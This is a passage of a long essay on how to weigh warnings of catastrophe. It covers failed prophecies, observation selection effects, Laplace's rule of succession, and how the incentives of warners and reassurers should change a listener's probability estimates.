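The fear that computers would mishandle the year 2000 was correct. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Predictions of a general collapse were probably exaggerated. Repairing the most important systems in advance was sensible, but many owners of less important ones could have waited to see what broke.

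These cases suggest how to test a warner's claim to have prevented a disaster. Someone must have taken a precaution large enough and early enough to matter. Places that prepared less should have fared worse. Where no such comparison is possible, as with the ozone layer, early damage should have appeared and then eased when people removed the cause. Without such evidence, the warner may still be right, but the listener has no reason to stop counting the prediction as a failure.

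### Extinction leaves nobody to record it

Unlike a famine, human extinction would leave nobody to record that a prediction of it was correct. Any extinction prediction that people can look back on must therefore have failed, however great the danger was.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applied this point to catastrophes from outside Earth, such as asteroid impacts and nearby exploding stars. It argued that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that these disasters are rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. This distortion of the evidence is called an observation selection effect. Our survival is consistent with the average neighbourhood in space being sterilised every 10,000 years and ours having been extremely lucky.

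They then looked for evidence that would be free of the effect. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and life on Earth might have survived to observe it if one had. Vacuum decay was the hardest case because nobody could observe it elsewhere and survive. It is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

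For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes strike a given region once every τ years on average, the chance that the region escapes for t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, few regions would have lasted long enough for planets to form as late as the Earth did. Most observers would then live on older planets, and the Earth's late formation would be surprising. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

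The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation contains a basic error. If planets face a constant rate of destruction, those that form early and those that form late have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so we can't infer the rate from the date when the Earth formed. The calculation works only if catastrophes prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy existing ones, and asteroid impacts can destroy only planets that already exist.

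Kent is right about asteroids and most of the other examples, so his objection refutes Tegmark and Bostrom's general method. It is weaker against vacuum decay, which would leave nowhere for a planet to form, and so may not refute their argument in the case where they most needed it.

Kent also disputed their reassurance about particle accelerators. They put the risk that an accelerator destroys the Earth at no more than one in a trillion per year, assuming that natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often. He replied that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the evidence supported a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion. With six billion people alive, that is 0.6 expected deaths a year, before counting future generations.

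Neither argument sets a limit on dangers that depend on new technology. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not cover nuclear annihilation or engineered microorganisms.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that selection can also hide disasters that observers might survive. Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes half of all planets and kills everyone on 90% of those it strikes. Out of 100 planets, 50 escape, 45 are struck and lose everyone, and 5 are struck but have survivors. Observers will find traces of the disaster on only 5 of the 55 planets that still have life, or 9%. They may conclude that it is rare, although it struck half the planets.

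In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) denies that this biases our estimates. Suppose that besides those dangerous planets there are 100 safe ones, and the disaster strikes only one of the safe ones. Suppose also that we don't know which kind we live on, and we find no trace of the disaster.

If we take our survival for granted, we count only the planets with living observers. Among these, the record is clean on 50 of the 55 dangerous planets, about 91%, and on nearly all the safe ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1 in favour of safety, so the clean record is almost no evidence of safety. If we also treat our survival as evidence, we should count all the planets. Then 50 of the 100 dangerous planets have living observers and a clean record, compared with 99 of the 100 safe ones. The ratio is about 2, the same as we would get if we ignored selection.

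The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad helps to show why survival might count as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. It is more sensible for the prisoner to suspect that they meant to miss than to reason that his survival needs no explanation because he could not wonder about it if he were dead.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow argument can reply that, given enough planets, somebody will survive however great the danger, so the existence of survivors is no surprise. That is true, but we also know the more specific fact that this planet survived. The critics' case seems stronger, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. If the critics are right, humanity's long survival is evidence that nature rarely destroys species like ours. It is much weaker evidence about the danger from weapons or machines that have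 existed for less than a century.

Selection matters less for disasters that nearly everybody survives. Plagues, wars and small asteroid impacts leave witnesses, so past cases can be used to estimate how often they happen. Tegmark and Bostrom note that astronomers have measured the rates of impacts and exploding stars without this bias. Extrapolating from small disasters to extinction is riskier, because the worst disaster may work differently from smaller ones.

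Near misses provide evidence about a disaster that has never happened. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. Suppose there had been five such incidents, each with a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war in all five would be 0.9 to the power 5, or about 59%. People who counted only wars would see a perfect record, despite the 41% chance of war. The 10% is the weak point of this calculation, since experts may disagree about how close an incident came to war. But they can investigate who had to make which decision and what other safeguards remained, which they can't do for a disaster that has had no near misses.

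### One class of warnings or several

Suppose 100 independent warnings have failed and someone issues another. Laplace's rule of succession, which earlier gave 1/176 for the list of failed apocalypses, puts the chance that the new warning is right at 1/102, or about 1%.

As before, every possible success rate p, from 0 to 1, starts out equally likely. If the rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, so the failures make high rates very improbable. The chance that the next warning succeeds is the average of the remaining possible rates, each weighted by how well it explains the failures:

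∫ p(1 − p)^100 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^100 dp = (1/10,302) ÷ (1/101) = 1/102

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result can't reach zero, however many warnings fail. But it could reasonably be lower than 1%, because the rule starts by giving the first warning a 50% chance of being right, which is far too high for a prediction that the world will end. A listener who started at 1%, and was about as sure of that figure as if it came from 100 earlier cases, would be at 0.5% after the 100 failures.

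The warnings must also be independent. If the 100 warnings were copies of ten original ones, such as newspaper stories repeating the same famine forecast, they would count as only ten failures, and the rule would give 1/12, or 8.3%.

The track record also depends on which warnings count as the same kind. Suppose 90 of the 100 came from religious prophets and ten from scientists in the relevant field. Someone judging an eleventh scientist's warning could use all 100 or only the ten. In his list, Petillo similarly set the religious prophecies aside and named four warnings that he thought many relevant experts had supported: overpopulation, ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear war. He called the overpopulation warning false and the other three true or probably true, though at least partly averted.

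| Class of warnings | Past cases | Came true | Laplace's estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and scientific together | 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Scientific only | 10 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Petillo's four, counting averted dangers as true | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| Petillo's four, counting only actual extinctions | 4 | 0 | 17% |

The last two rows use the same four cases and differ only in what counts as coming true. Neither is a good estimate, because Petillo made the list from memory and four cases are far too few.

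The choice of reference class can also change which action is justified. An estimate of 1% is below the 2% threshold in the earlier precaution example, while 8.3% is well above it.

Warners can exploit this freedom by choosing a smaller class, which gives a higher estimate when all the cases have failed because it contains fewer failures. If someone insists that a danger is unlike anything before, the class contains no past cases and the rule gives 50%. Sceptics can lower the estimate for everybody by adding more failed prophets to the list.

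One way to limit this is to check whether the record supports a split. If all 100 warnings share one unknown success rate, the chance that all of them fail is 1/101, by the same method. If the prophets and the scientists have unrelated rates, it is 1/91 × 1/11, or 1/1,001. The failures therefore favour a single class by about ten to one. A listener who started undecided would now put the probability of a single class at about 91% and of a split at about 9%. The estimated chance that the next scientist is right would be 0.91 × 1.0% + 0.09 × 8.3%, or about 1.7%.

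Other evidence could justify a larger adjustment. The better record of the scientists in Mazur's study is some independent reason to judge scientists separately from other warners, but it is a weaker reason because those scientists were not predicting the end of the world.

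## What people gain by warning and by reassuring

Critics of people who warn of catastrophe usually cite past failed warnings, but they also complain that warners gain by raising the alarm. Warners reply that those who call a danger imaginary often have more money at stake. Both charges are easy to make because nearly everyone who speaks publicly about a danger stands to gain something, but finding out whether the gain changed what they said is much harder. Researchers have measured the effect of company money on drug trials well, and the pull of bad news on readers fairly well. For most other motives, they have only case histories.

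### Attention

Headline experiments at the American website Upworthy provide an unusually good test of the newsroom belief that bad news sells. Between January 2013 and April 2015, its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with about 2.8 million clicks in total, in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. Because the competing headlines led to the same story, the news itself could not explain why one got more clicks than another. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

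On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. At that rate, a headline shown a million times would get about 13,900 clicks, and one more negative word would add about 320. That gain is useful to an editor who publishes thousands of headlines. The effect appeared even on a site that advertised itself as a source of positive news.

But the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are much milder than a prediction of catastrophe. When Robertson and colleagues looked at separate emotions, sad words brought more clicks, frightening words brought slightly fewer, and angry words had no clear effect. Before seeing the data, they had predicted that fear would attract readers. Since a warning of catastrophe appeals mainly to fear, this experiment is little evidence that such warnings win readers.

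Fear may still help a story to spread. Sharing is public, unlike clicking, so people may share a story to be seen raising the alarm, and some earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* adds evidence on negative news in general. Such sharing would, according to the paper, give journalists a reason to produce more of it. Even then, the gain goes to the publisher. We can only infer that the scientist or campaigner in the story gains too, though this fits Rode and Fischbeck's finding that hedged forecasts had a smaller presence online.

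### Donations and rewards

In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reported that children faced a serious cancer risk from Alar, a chemical that growers used to keep apples on the tree. The television programme *60 Minutes* covered the report, apple sales fell sharply, and within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops. In a memo that *The Wall Street Journal* printed, David Fenton, the publicist behind the campaign, later wrote that he had designed it to bring the council money from the public.

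Outsiders seldom get such direct evidence of a financial motive, but an organisation that sincerely believed apples were endangering children would also want money to continue its work. The memo does not show that the council exaggerated the danger. In their review, Hansen and Tickner did not accept that Alar was a false alarm.

Nobody seems to have tested how donations affect the accuracy of warnings by comparing groups that depend on them with groups that don't, and checking whose warnings about the same hazards proved right. Mazur's count of 31 health warnings comes closest. It found that citizen advocates had a worse record than research scientists, but government officials, who don't depend on donations, also had a poor record.

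There is better evidence that money can bring out true warnings. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the recovered money, and many such frauds occur in health care. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to exclude frivolous accusations and found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. If the rewards explain the difference, employees in other industries probably kept quiet about real frauds because speaking up didn't pay.

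### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some firms gain from a warning because it leads to rules that hurt their competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle gave this idea its usual name in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists in the American South supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping it. Yandle thought regulations with both kinds of supporter tend to last.

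A rule can favour large firms even if it applies to every firm. In 2007 the toymaker Mattel recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint, and the next year Congress required independent safety tests for children's products. If a test costs $5,000, it adds half a cent per toy in a run of a million, but $50 per toy in a run of a hundred. Small toymakers protested that the tests would ruin them. Mattel, whose products had helped cause the scare, obtained permission to use its own laboratories and gained an advantage over workshops that had never sold a toy with lead paint.

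The lead and the risks to children were real, though. Yandle's theory helps predict who will support a rule, but a real danger can attract the same supporters as an imaginary one. The theory can also hold when the Baptists are sincere and don't know that the bootleggers exist.

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from histories like this one, which writers choose because they fit it. Such histories can't show how often a firm's interests lie behind a warning, and large firms have also fought many safety rules. Critics of the big AI companies now accuse them of acting as bootleggers.

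### When everyone repeats the same alarm

A warning can win support even from people who have nothing to gain by it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explain how this happens. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. Each mention makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable, which leads more people to mention it. Some join in because they take the number of worried people as evidence, and others because they fear their neighbours will think them callous if they express doubts. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start this process availability entrepreneurs. The Alar scare was one of their examples.

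People who reason perfectly well can still be misled when they treat each other's opinions as evidence. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and each of a hundred residents of a street has an independent, private clue about it that is right two times in three. They announce their opinions in turn. The first two have clues that point to danger, and both say so. The third has a clue that points to safety, but the other two clues outweigh it, so she also says the danger is real. Everyone after her is in the same position, so all hundred residents end up agreeing because of two clues. If there is no danger, the chance that the first two clues are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

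Reassurance can spread the same way. If the danger is real, there is also a one-in-nine chance that the first two clues point to safety and the whole street ends up reassured. Someone who wants to start either cascade only has to influence the first few speakers.

In laboratory games with clues of this sort, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. Outside the laboratory, a cascade is hard to distinguish from justified public worry, because in both cases more people start talking about the danger. Kuran and Sunstein's examples therefore depend on their own judgement that the fear went beyond the evidence.

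### Why an extreme forecast can pay

In a simple example, 20 economists all think there is a 10% chance of a financial crash next year, and those whose forecasts prove right will share the fame equally. If all 20 predict no crash, each can expect 0.9/20, or 4.5%, of the fame. An economist who switches to predicting a crash can expect 10%, since nobody else will share the fame if it happens. A second economist also gains slightly by switching, but a third would not. The two who predict a crash then share a 10% chance of the fame and the other 18 share a 90% chance, so each of the 20 can expect 5%.

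Two of the economists will therefore forecast a crash that none of the 20 thinks is likely, and a listener learns nothing from them. The two become famous if the crash comes, and if it doesn't, they can forecast one again next year, and few people will look up their old forecasts.

In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) analysed a general version of this contest and found that forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another when the winner takes everything. They also considered forecasters who want to seem well informed to a public that compares their forecasts with what happens. If the public takes forecasts at face value, these forecasters gain by moving towards what everyone already expects, because the result is most likely to be near that. Once the public allows for this, the forecasts become vaguer instead of biased.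 Concern for reputation may therefore make forecasters bolder if people remember only their successes, but more cautious if someone checks all their forecasts.

Some real forecasts fit this account. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) found that forecasters of American economic growth strayed further from the consensus if they worked in businesses that benefited more from publicity. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists and found that those who were best at predicting extreme results had worse records overall. So someone who correctly predicted one disaster may just predict disasters often.

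These economists made forecasts regularly, and the results soon came in. Nobody has comparable data on people who predict famine or the end of civilisation. People still remember Ehrlich's failed predictions. Someone who predicts human extinction can't become famous for being right, so any reputational reward for that forecast must come from the attention it gets beforehand.

### After the flood that never came

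In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined her group by pretending to believe. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the committed members kept their faith after the day passed without a flood, and sought converts more actively than ever before.

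Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with what one knows or has done. Charles Laughead, a doctor in the group, had lost his job for promoting its beliefs. If he admitted that there would be no flood, he would have to accept that he had lost it for nothing. Continuing to believe was more comfortable, and new converts would make that easier. If people who warn of catastrophe generally behaved like this, their confidence after a failed prediction would not be evidence that they had good reasons for it.

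In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the political scientist Thomas Kelly argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's account was false and that the group had been recruiting eagerly before the flood was due. Riecken himself wrote on 18 December that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". Martin's messages from outer space had told her since April to find followers, and Laughead had written to editors about the prophecy.

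The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. They and their observers made up a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night when the saucers failed to come, he walked out, told Laughead that his own faith was weakening and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." His reply sounds like a perfect example of Festinger's theory, but Riecken had prompted it. Riecken then went back inside and said his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood.

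The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later gained new followers, but she doesn't defend the prophecy anywhere in the 24 volumes of her teachings. Kelly also lists later studies that did not replicate what Festinger reported, including one of a Pentecostal group and two of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who recruited less successfully after failed predictions.

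Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, also disputes other scholars' conclusion that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Researchers find it easier to study groups that still exist, so they overlook many that collapsed. He says that of five groups one influential review cited as survivors, two broke up immediately and a third lost much of its membership.

Defenders of Festinger have some good replies. In *Cognitive dissonance and journalism*, the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones points out that the theory never implied that belief always grows stronger after a failed prediction, or that the effect lasts forever. The 1956 book set five conditions for the effect, including deep conviction, an action that is hard to undo and support from other believers. Many experiments on other kinds of conflict also support the theory. A commenter on a forum post, *Debunking when prophecy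 fails*, observed that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues were an excellent example of the effect, because they campaigned for their theory after their own prediction had failed.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly paid too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after 1954. Kelly accepts that all three went on believing in messages from outer space, and found no record that either of the Laugheads formally took back the prophecy. The case suggests that people can quietly drop a failed prediction while keeping the outlook behind it. Similarly, after losing his bet, Ehrlich still expected metals to become expensive "eventually". A few case histories can't show how common this is, and *When Prophecy Fails* is no longer good evidence that failure makes warners more insistent.

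### Sales and avoided rules

People who offer reassurance often have something to sell, and occasionally a contract specifies how much money depends on the reassurance. Boeing agreed to take $1 million off the price of every 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to tell regulators that the new aircraft flew much like the old one. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that most pilots had never heard of repeatedly pushed the nose down. A congressional committee that investigated the crashes described the agreement in 2020 as one of the financial pressures on Boeing.

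Medicine is the best source for measuring how funding affects research results, rather than relying on individual cases, because hundreds of researchers have tested similar products with and without company money. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

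| What the review compared | Company-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 |

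If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The sponsored studies were about as careful as the others by most standard checks, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment, so the difference must come from something else. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

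Companies may also get better results honestly, by paying for trials only when a product looks promising. That can't explain what Heres and colleagues (2006) found in trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the trials that a manufacturer paid for, the reported outcome favoured that manufacturer's drug. The paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, describes the problem.

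These figures are strong evidence that money affects what researchers report about benefits. They are weaker evidence about reassurance, because the confidence interval for harms includes both no effect and an effect in the opposite direction. Barnes and Bero provide more direct evidence about reassurance in a 1998 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, which examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Twenty-nine of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75.

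The industry may have hired people who already held this view, so the study doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Either way, someone reading one of the reviews would have seen much the same conclusion.

### Campaigns to create doubt

Tobacco companies could go on selling cigarettes without new restrictions if the public and the government believed that the science was unsettled, so they did not need to prove that smoking was safe. Brown & Williamson, one of these companies, wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

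Hansen and Tickner write that leaked documents and other sources have revealed similar planning elsewhere. Some regulated firms recruited respected scientists, media experts and politicians in advance, to call on if anyone linked a product to a hazard. The strategy included claims of over-regulation. Hansen and Tickner suggest this may help explain why so few of the 88 alleged false alarms they reviewed turned out to be false.

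Some direct evidence supports that suggestion. Four works supplied most of the 88 cases, and one was by Steven Milloy, a critic of what he calls junk science. He had run the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which the tobacco company Philip Morris had helped set up through a public relations firm. *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) traces this history through the industry's own documents. The connection is a good reason to check Milloy's examples, which Hansen and Tickner did. Another of the four works was by Mazur, who had no such connection, so industry campaigns can't be the whole explanation.

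The documents prove that these campaigns took place, but nobody has measured how much they delayed regulation or how many people they persuaded. The European Environment Agency, which published the review, has its own interest, because it looks more useful if most warnings are correct.

### Pride and loyalty

People also offer reassurance to protect their opinion of themselves. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, describes how American health officials came to promote fluoride in drinking water. In 1945 they began a ten-year experiment to test whether it prevented tooth decay. Early results were good, a group of enthusiastic dentists pressed for immediate action, and the officials gave way. By 1951, when the experiment was only about half finished, the main dental and medical associations had endorsed fluoridation.

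Mazur calls this reckless, since the officials had little evidence about the long-term effects of small doses. They had nothing to sell, but they saw themselves as protectors of public health and were proud of what looked like a great success. Supporters portrayed their opponents as extremists, although some opponents were respectable scientists with sensible worries. By the 1990s there was a much better case that fluoridation was safe, and the officials seem to have been right, though they had become certain too early.

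Loyalty to a cause can affect both warners and reassurers. In the 1950s dispute over fallout from nuclear tests, the physicist Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, supported the tests. The chemist Linus Pauling opposed them and warned that a series of large tests might kill 100,000 people. According to Mazur, supporters of the tests exaggerated the benefits and played down the risks, while opponents did the reverse. Scientists who disagreed about the arms race also disagreed about the effects of small doses of radiation, although politics should have no bearing on that question. This pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but it is Mazur's interpretation rather than a measurement.

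### The collider and its comfortable margin

Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. A group of physicists led by Wit Busza argued on theoretical grounds that this could not happen. They also argued from experience, since cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

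The argument from experience only puts an upper limit on the risk, and the limit depends on how cautious the assumptions are. One set of cautious assumptions limited the chance of disaster over the collider's ten years to no more than about 1 in 10,000. Busza's group wrote that this still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) replied in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure. With six billion people alive, it would allow for 600,000 expected deaths.

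A second group calculated that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth over the ten years was at most 2 in 100 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. That is 50 million periods of ten years. If the risk in each period were that high, the chance of destroying the Earth over the whole time would be about 63%.

After Kent criticised the first report, Busza's group wrote a second version without the reassuring phrases. The group now said that it did not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable, and that the theoretical arguments were convincing enough by themselves. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not ask the government to approve the collider again or tell the press about the change. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

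Physicists wanted the collider to run, and the people in charge of such machines choose which scientists to consult about their safety. Both groups that assessed the risk made mistakes that favoured going ahead. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could coincidence. Kent did not accuse anyone of dishonesty and suspected that Busza's group had simply been confused. He objected to letting the consulted scientists decide by their own standards how much risk is acceptable. He wanted general agreement on a limit well before any such experiment, and a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

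### What warners lose

Giving a warning can harm the person who gives it, which people who accuse warners of profiting from alarm seldom mention. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied employees who exposed fraud under their own names. In 82% of cases, the employees said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts and concerns fraud rather than catastrophe, but it is one of the few measurements available.

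The engineer Roger Boisjoly worked for the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before its launch in January 1986, he and his colleagues argued that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly told the official inquiry what had happened. Although people soon knew he had been right, colleagues shunned him, and he left the company.

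The losses people risk by warning depend heavily on who they are. Ehrlich remained a professor at Stanford after the famines he predicted did not happen. An employee who warns about an employer's product has no such protection, so employees, who often have the best information about a danger, may also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

People who give warnings also face legal threats. A pesticide manufacturer threatened to sue Rachel Carson's publisher before *Silent Spring* appeared. After apple growers failed to win damages from the makers of *60 Minutes* over Alar, more than a dozen American states passed laws that made it easier to sue people who wrongly call a food unsafe. Texas cattle ranchers used one of these laws to sue Oprah Winfrey after her television show discussed mad cow disease in 1996. She won, but few others who give warnings could have afforded the trial. In January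 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours, after he had told colleagues about patients with what turned out to be COVID-19.

Reassurance can also lead to prosecution. In early 2009 small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician, predicted a larger one from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists do not accept. The authorities reported him to the police for causing alarm. A group of experts met in the city on 31 March, and a civil protection official told the public there was no cause for concern. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. Two years later appeal judges acquitted the scientists and upheld the official's conviction, but shortened his sentence.

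## How much a speaker's motive should count

Listeners should usually trust a warning less when they learn that the warner stands to gain from it. How much less depends on how likely the warner would have been to give the same warning if there had been no danger.

### A motive in numbers

In the earlier example, a danger had a 1% chance of being real before anybody spoke. The warner spoke up about 80% of real dangers and 10% of unreal ones, so a warning raised the probability to about 7.5%. Suppose a motive, like the public appetite for doom, changes only how often the warner speaks up about unreal dangers.

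| Warner | Chance of a warning when there is no danger | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses by warning | 2% | 40 | 29% |
| Has no particular motive | 10% | 8 | 7.5% |
| Gains somewhat by warning | 40% | 2 | 2% |
| Would warn whether or not the danger was real | 80% | 1 | 1% |

For the warner who gains somewhat, the probability is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.99 × 0.4), or 1.98%. That is just below the 2% threshold for taking the precaution in the earlier example, so a motive of this size can change what a listener should do.

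But even the strongest motive in the table only brings the probability of danger back to 1%, where it was before the warning. A warning lowers that probability only if the warner is less likely to speak up about a real danger than an unreal one. For example, a firm might invent faults in a rival's product but keep quiet about real ones that its own product shares. If it spoke up about 40% of real faults and 80% of imaginary ones, its warning would lower the probability of a real fault from 1% to 0.5%. Few warners behave this way, so a warning from someone with a motive to give it is rarely a reason to feel safer.

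The same applies to people who offer reassurance. If a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, its statement leaves the probability at 1% and gives no reason to think the product is dangerous.

The 29% figure for people who warn against their own interest is probably too high, because the threat of losing a job also discourages true warnings. If such people warn of only 20% of real dangers, a warning from one of them raises the probability to about 9%.

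Often the listener doesn't know whether the warner is biased. Suppose the warner is equally likely to have no particular motive or to be someone who would warn regardless. The chance that the warning is right is then 1.8%, lower than the 4% or so that comes from averaging 7.5% and 1%. The biased warner raises most of the false alarms, so hearing a warning makes it more likely that the warner is biased.

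In the Cochrane review of drug and device studies, company money made favourable results 1.27 times as likely. If a motive raised the false alarm rate by that factor, from 10% to 12.7%, a warning would still raise the probability to 6%. Reviewers with tobacco links were seven times as likely as other reviewers to call passive smoking harmless. A sevenfold increase in the false alarm rate, to 70%, would leave the probability at 1.1%. Both studies measured favourable findings about products, so it is a guess that motives to warn have effects of similar size, but the range suggests that a conflict of interest can justify discounting a warning anywhere from slightly to almost completely.

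### When a keen warner stays silent

When someone with a strong motive to warn stays silent, that is evidence of safety. For example, a campaign group that raises money from scares about pesticides might speak up about 98% of the dangerous pesticides it examines and 80% of the harmless ones. If a new pesticide has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the group examines it and says nothing, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

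A group's silence is informative only if the group has looked for the danger and is more likely to speak when the danger is real. People who warn about a random 80% of everything provide no information, whether they speak or stay silent. Silence from employees who would lose their jobs for speaking is also weak evidence, since they might keep quiet even if the danger were real.

### When several people warn

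Two independent warners with a 10% false alarm rate are much more persuasive than one. Each multiplies the odds by eight, so together they raise the odds from 1:99 to 64:99, a probability of about 39%. If the second warner only repeats the first, the probability stays at 7.5%.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose the second warner is equally likely to have investigated separately or merely repeated the first. The probability is then about 12%, much closer to the figure for one warner than to the figure for two. Someone who sees fifty signatures on an open letter should therefore try to find out how many signatories investigated for themselves.

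Like copying, a shared motive can make agreement weaker evidence. If two people work for the same firm and both would gain from a scare, whatever leads one to raise a false alarm is likely to lead the other to raise it too. Agreement is stronger evidence when people have different things to gain, or when some of them would have preferred the opposite conclusion.

### Four tests of a suspected motive

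Nobody can look up a warner's false alarm rate, so listeners have to judge it indirectly. Four questions help, though each can mislead.

**Did the belief come before the incentive?** If people were worried before they could gain by it, the gain did not create the worry. But an incentive can affect whose views the public hears. Suppose ten of a hundred scientists think a product is harmless, and its manufacturer funds only those ten. All ten pass this test because they held their view before the funding, yet the public gets a distorted picture of scientific opinion. An incentive may also keep someone believing something after the evidence has turned against it, as losing his job may have done to Charles Laughead.

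**Do people without the stake agree?** An independent drug trial is preferable to the manufacturer's because the people running it have no stake in the result. But people with no stake in a subject often know less about it. Scott Alexander discusses several examples in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). If a plumber and a teacher debate a pay cut for teachers, the teacher has more at stake but probably knows more about schools. If King Edward and a Jew debate whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be perverse to discount the Jew's arguments because he has more to lose. Alexander found no clear principle for when to trust the affected party more or less, and he suspects that most people choose whichever rule favours their own side.

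A costly signal of a belief is a sacrifice that someone who did not hold the belief would not make, such as resigning from a well-paid job to criticise the employer. Such sacrifices are good evidence that a speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host, taught that the Rapture would occur on 21 May 2011, when God would take the saved to heaven and leave everybody else to suffer. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered his followers $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. The followers chose in private, so they had no audience to impress, and they had a reason to answer truthfully because the researchers flipped coins to decide which choices to honour with cheques.

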